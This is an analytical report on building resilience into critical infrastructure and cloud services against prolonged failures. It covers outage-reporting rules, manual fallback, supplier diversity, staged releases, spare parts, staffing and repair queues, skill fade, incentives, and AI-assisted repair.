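The detailed NIS2 rules for cloud services require a company to report an outage if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The company must also report if the service is partly unavailable for more than an hour to over 5 percent of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. Microsoft's November outage would almost certainly have met that threshold if enough Europeans lost their email, but an American company would probably not have to report the same failure under CIRCIA.

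Thresholds like these can still miss a slow decline. A cloud service that went down completely for 20 minutes every day would be down for about 122 hours a year without ever passing the 30-minute limit. NIS2's rules for cloud and other digital services and DORA's rules for finance, both from the EU, partly address this by requiring a company to treat smaller incidents as one reportable incident if they happen at least twice within six months and are serious enough in total. But the incidents must also have the same apparent root cause, so this requirement is of little use when nobody knows why the service keeps failing.

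## What keeps services running through long periods of failure

A hospital with paper forms and nurses who have practiced using them can keep treating patients while its computers are failing, even if nobody knows why. This preparation helps whether the cause is sabotage, a bad patch or worn-out equipment, so it is especially valuable when nobody can tell which it is.

### The Carnegie agenda

*Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026, argues broadly for building resilience into infrastructure that uses AI. Pendleton and colleagues compare AI with the internet, which utilities began connecting their systems to in the 1990s. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The stakes are higher now because AI is becoming part of how utilities operate. When an AI model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert,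 but a failure in a utility's control system could cut off power or water.

They propose applying to AI the practices engineers already use when they bring new technology into critical systems. They address this proposal to every branch of the US federal and state governments, and to companies and nonprofit groups. In *From Code to Concrete*, Bob Kolasky, one of the three, calls more specifically for mapping the systems AI depends on, strengthening them, and testing whether a failure in one component would spread to the rest.

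Timing is central to the argument. Pendleton and colleagues want operators and governments to act before AI is so deeply embedded that correcting mistakes becomes too expensive. They also think the AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost. That is plausible for the companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, but less so for a small town's water utility, which might adopt AI to save money and has no share in the boom.

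CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is the obvious body to lead the federal part, but it may not be able to do much. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency promised guidance about dependence on outside suppliers but mentioned AI only briefly. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger) reports that the agency is also reducing its services for critical infrastructure.

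Industry has a similar agenda. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, drawing on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition represents companies that sell security for industrial equipment, so it has an interest in more security spending, but it also wants services to cope better with disruption.

The Carnegie agenda concerns AI that operators choose to use. A hospital that uses no AI could still lose service to an AI-assisted attack or a rushed patch, so it needs more general protection.

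### Running a service by hand

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to a report held by the National Security Archive. They also disrupted the backup power for a telephone system, which made it harder for repair staff to communicate. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) reports that the companies switched off their compromised controls, sent engineers to work the substations by hand, and restored power in six hours.

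*Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, by the industrial security company Dragos, credits the quick return of customers' power largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. It adds that the operators then worked without automation for almost a year.

Manual fallback takes a lot of people. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40, minus holidays and sick leave. The Ukrainian attack affected about 30 substations, so keeping one person at each would have taken about 150 people. A utility can use fewer by sending crews only when a switch needs moving, but then each fault takes longer to fix.

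In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber defense agency, asks operators to be able to disconnect their vital systems from all other networks for three months and still deliver critical services. It also asks them to be able to rebuild those systems completely, using offline backups and spare equipment placed where crews can reach it quickly. The Directorate accepts that many operators will struggle at first because of their network design or limited staff.

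Follow-up guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, *CI Fortify* (2026), explains how to prepare. An operator lists the minimum set of systems it needs and decides how much power or water its most important customers must receive. It then finds every connection to those systems and builds points where it can cut those connections. As a crisis grows, it can disconnect in steps, starting with remote workers and ending with complete isolation.

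The guidance recommends testing all the vital systems, because a test of only a few can miss a dependency. For example, a water company's pumps might pass when tested alone because the control room still relays a clock signal from the office network, but fail once the control room is offline too. A full test is more expensive and disruptive, which is probably why managers would prefer a partial one.

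CISA gives American operators similar advice, recommending that they plan for weeks or months of isolation and rehearse manual operation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* that the advice is not binding, but that a company that ignored it would find this hard to defend after an incident.

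### Suppliers that do not share a weakness

Microsoft's November 2026 outage affected organizations that had little in common except their email supplier. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) reports that some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing. More than 90 countries and territories each had at least 1,000 outage reports.

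A second supplier can greatly reduce downtime, but the benefit depends on how often both suppliers fail for the same reason. If each is down for a share U of the time, and a fraction β of that downtime comes from shared causes, then the share of time in which both are down is approximately

βU + ((1 − β)U)²

With 99.9 percent availability, U is 0.001, and one supplier alone is down for 8.76 hours a year. Two independent suppliers would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. If only 5 percent of the downtime has a shared cause, such as a cloud provider that both suppliers use, they would both be down for 27 minutes. That is still a twentieth of the downtime with one supplier, but a third supplier with the same weakness would hardly reduce it further. It would be better to find out what the first two have in common.

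The customer pays for two services and has to train staff on both. The second service may also not help when other people depend on the first. During the Microsoft outage, reports of trouble with Google's Gmail rose to more than 40 times the normal level, probably because messages to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed Gmail.

Diversity across a country, by contrast, makes an acute catastrophe less likely but doesn't improve the average hospital's availability. If half of all hospitals use one supplier and half use another that is equally reliable, each hospital loses its email as often as before. But when one supplier fails, the hospitals using the other can still take patients and pass on messages.

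Kehoe writes that European Union financial regulators and the UK Treasury have named Microsoft a critical technology provider to their financial sectors. Closer supervision can make a dominant supplier more careful, but its customers are still all exposed to any weakness it has.

### Staged releases and error budgets

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, had two major outages in late 2025. According to InfoQ (2026), the first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected roughly 28 percent of applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Both followed changes to settings that reached hundreds of data centers almost at once. Cloudflare already released new software in stages and automatically reversed the release if something went wrong, but it did not do this for settings.

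A faulty change released to every customer at once might disrupt service for each of them for 130 minutes. If the change first goes to 1 percent of customers and an automatic check reverses it after 10 minutes, the average disruption across all customers is 6 seconds, or 1/1,300 as long.

Cloudflare extended staged release to its settings in a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took more than two quarters. On 1 May 2026, it announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the work was finished. Cloudflare says that the measures would have avoided both outages. The company was judging its own work against failures whose causes it already knew, so outages with unfamiliar causes will be a better test. In February, partway through the program, Cloudflare had another outage, in which some customers who use their own internet addresses lost their routes to the internet.

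The changes behind Cloudflare's outages were meant to improve security or detect bots. During an attack, a company may need to make such changes everywhere within minutes, with no time to roll them out in stages. Automatic reversal also works only if the check measures what users care about. A payment system might respond quickly to every request while recording the wrong amounts, and a check on speed would miss the error. Some changes, such as deleting old records, are impossible to reverse.

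An error budget limits how many changes engineers can make while a service is doing badly. A service with a 99.9 percent target may be down for 43 minutes in 30 days. In an example policy that Google's engineers have published, a team that has used up its budget stops all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target. The number of changes a team can afford is

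changes = budget in minutes / (change failure rate × minutes lost per fault)

If 2 percent of changes cause a fault and each fault lasts 10 minutes, a team can make about 215 changes a month. A team that uses AI to make 430 changes a month must halve either its change failure rate or its repair time, or it will spend part of each month waiting to make more changes.

The evidence for error budgets is indirect. Google's engineers estimated in 2016 that changes to running systems caused about 70 percent of outages, which suggests that halting changes would prevent many failures. But a halt delays improvements that customers were expecting, and the postponed changes may arrive together in one large, risky release. The exception for security patches is also a serious gap now that AI finds so many flaws, because a team could use up its error budget on faulty patches and still have to keep installing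 them.

### Spare parts and shared software

A lasting rise in failures requires more spare parts than a brief emergency does, and long delivery times increase the number needed. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) in 2025. The table shows how many spare transformers a utility needs for at least a 95 percent chance of covering every failure while it waits for a replacement, assuming failures are independent.

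| Average failures a year | Wait for a replacement | Spares needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 9 |

A spare transformer can cost millions of dollars and may never be used. Utilities can save money by sharing spares, which works well if they rarely need them at the same time. If every utility's transformers start failing more often, the shared stock runs out just when replacements are hardest to buy. Spares can also have the same design fault as the transformers they replace.

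Shared software also needs people to maintain it, but its users often assume that someone else is paying for that work. In 2014, researchers found a serious flaw, known as Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted much of the world's internet traffic. At the time, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies then paid for more developers and for security reviews. The computer scientist James Walden studied the project in 2020 and found that its code and working practices had improved substantially.

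This is some of the best evidence that paying maintainers helps, though OpenSSL also had more attention and volunteers after Heartbleed, so money may not explain all of the improvement. Money also cannot fix every problem. PHP's developers delayed their repair partly because they could not agree on one, and a larger staff might have disagreed for just as long. A new paid maintainer could also be malicious, as Jia Tan was, so a project needs people with time to check one another's work.

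### Preparing for three days or for several years

The European Commission advised households in March 2025 to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. A kit of water, food, medicine, a torch and a battery radio is cheap, and it lets rescuers focus on people who cannot manage alone. Households with a kit also have less reason to join a rush on the shops, like the one in the United States in November 2026.

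Such a kit would have had limited use in South Africa in 2023, when a household on the typical schedule lost power for about 1,550 hours. The torch would have helped most evenings if the family could afford batteries, but the stored food and water would have run out early in the year unless they kept replacing them. A kit also can't make up for a canceled operation or a lost job.

Standing repair capacity matters more when failures go on for years. If faults arrive at random and repair times vary widely, the average wait before a single crew starts on a fault is approximately

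wait = average repair time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time the crew is busy. A crew that takes a day on average for each repair and is busy 80 percent of the time leaves each fault waiting for four days. If faults become 20 percent more common, the crew is busy 96 percent of the time and the wait rises to 24 days. At 25 percent more, the backlog grows without limit. A modest rise in faults can therefore cause a very large rise in downtime even if each repair is as quick as before.

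A second crew would reduce the 24-day wait to about seven hours. But each crew would then be idle more than half the time, and before faults increased, managers trying to save money would have seen the second crew as wasteful and easy to cut.

Borrowing crews works better in an acute emergency than in a long period of failure. American power companies routinely send workers to one another after hurricanes, because a storm damages one region and leaves others able to help. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that in a wider crisis operators will compete for the same vendors, fuel suppliers and incident responders. It suggests that operators avoid relying on outside help in the first stage of recovery where possible, and check in advance that their contracts promise priority support.

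Staff also get tired. Nurses can work long shifts using paper records for a week because they expect the computers to be working again soon. If the computers fail every month, some nurses will leave, and those who stay will have more shifts to cover. A plan for years of poor service therefore has to include enough staff for everyone to work normal hours, which is much more expensive than asking existing staff to work longer.

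### Backups that cause failures

Redundancy adds equipment and connections that can also fail. On 13 November 2026, the business software company Workday had an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) attributes it to an unintended connection between Workday's disaster recovery systems and its working databases. The FAA's failure on the same day also spread through a backup line.

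Whether a backup is worthwhile depends partly on how often the main system fails. If the main system fails ten times a year and the backup takes over in nine of every ten cases, the backup prevents nine outages a year. Only a very bad backup would cause that many itself. If the main system fails only once in ten years, the same backup prevents an outage about once in eleven years, and one outage caused by the backup in that time would cancel the benefit.

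The objection is therefore strongest for systems that are already very reliable and weakest for those in chronic decline. Simple backups also avoid much of the problem. For example, hospital staff can check a printed list of patients' allergies without overloading the network, though the list may be out of date.

### Skills that fade with automation

Manual fallback depends on people who still know what to do. In early 2020, about 24 million Americans lost their jobs, and many states ran their unemployment systems on COBOL, a programming language that few people still learned. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) describes how states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep paying benefits.

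Price expects AI to create similar shortages even if it automates less work than people predict. Students will avoid training for jobs they think are about to disappear, and employers may stop offering the training. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but ten years later hospitals still need radiologists. Price proposes programs to keep a reserve of people trained for essential work. Someone would have to pay these people for skills they might seldom use, and their practice would have to be realistic enough to maintain those skills.

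There is some direct evidence that skills fade. Researchers in Poland studied doctors who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń et al., 2025). The doctors found growths in 28 percent of examinations done without AI before it was introduced, and in 22 percent of those done without it afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

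Drills can slow the loss of skills if they cover the right ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they often had trouble tracking their position, deciding what to do next and recognizing instrument failures. If grid operators are similar, they should spend less of a drill throwing switches and more of it working out what has gone wrong.

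### Who pays for resilience

Companies often underinvest in resilience because other people bear much of the loss. For example, an outage with a 10 percent chance of happening each year might cost a company $40 million and its customers $200 million. Preventing it would save $24 million a year on average, but only $4 million of that would go to the company. If prevention costs $10 million a year, the company will sensibly decline, even though it and its customers would gain overall.

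Liability could correct this without covering the whole loss. In this example, a company that had to pay $60 million of its customers' losses would break even on prevention. But customers who sue usually have to show what caused their losses, and often they can't.

Standards for the service itself let a regulator check whether water is flowing without having to settle why it stopped. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed performance goals that would set a minimum level of delivery for essential services. Britain has used a version of this for electricity since 2002, rewarding or penalizing network companies according to how many interruptions their customers have and how long these last. Interruptions have become much rarer and shorter since then, although better equipment would probably have brought some improvement anyway. Such schemes may also lead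 companies to concentrate on cheap improvements in cities and neglect remote customers.

Insurers could also demand precautions, as they did for ransomware. But *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as pulling back from AI risks. A company that cannot buy insurance against AI failures has more reason to be careful, but it has no insurer with a financial interest in checking its precautions.

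### AI in maintenance and recovery

AI can shorten repairs by helping engineers find the cause of a failure. In 2024 Meta described a system that narrows thousands of recent software changes to a few hundred, then uses a language model to pick the five most likely causes. In tests on past incidents, those five included the right change 42 percent of the time.

If a typical repair takes four hours and a correct list saves two of them, the average falls to roughly 3 hours and 10 minutes. If a wrong list also wastes half an hour, the average is closer to 3 hours and 30 minutes, still about an eighth shorter than before. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so a current system would probably do better.

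AI can also write the fixes. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and successfully patched 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. For a small group of maintainers, a working patch is much more useful than another bug report, though someone still has to check that it doesn't break anything.

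Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI built to handle ordinary uncertainty struggles with cascades and crises unlike those it trained for. They recommend limiting how much AI-controlled machinery can do on its own, with closer human oversight when tasks are complex or mistakes would be more serious. On that principle, an AI system might schedule a pump inspection by itself but need a person's approval to open a dam's gates.

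A tool for recovery also has to work during the failure. A utility that had just disconnected its control systems from every outside network could not safely consult an AI assistant in the cloud. It would need a copy of the assistant on its own machines, or engineers who could manage without it.
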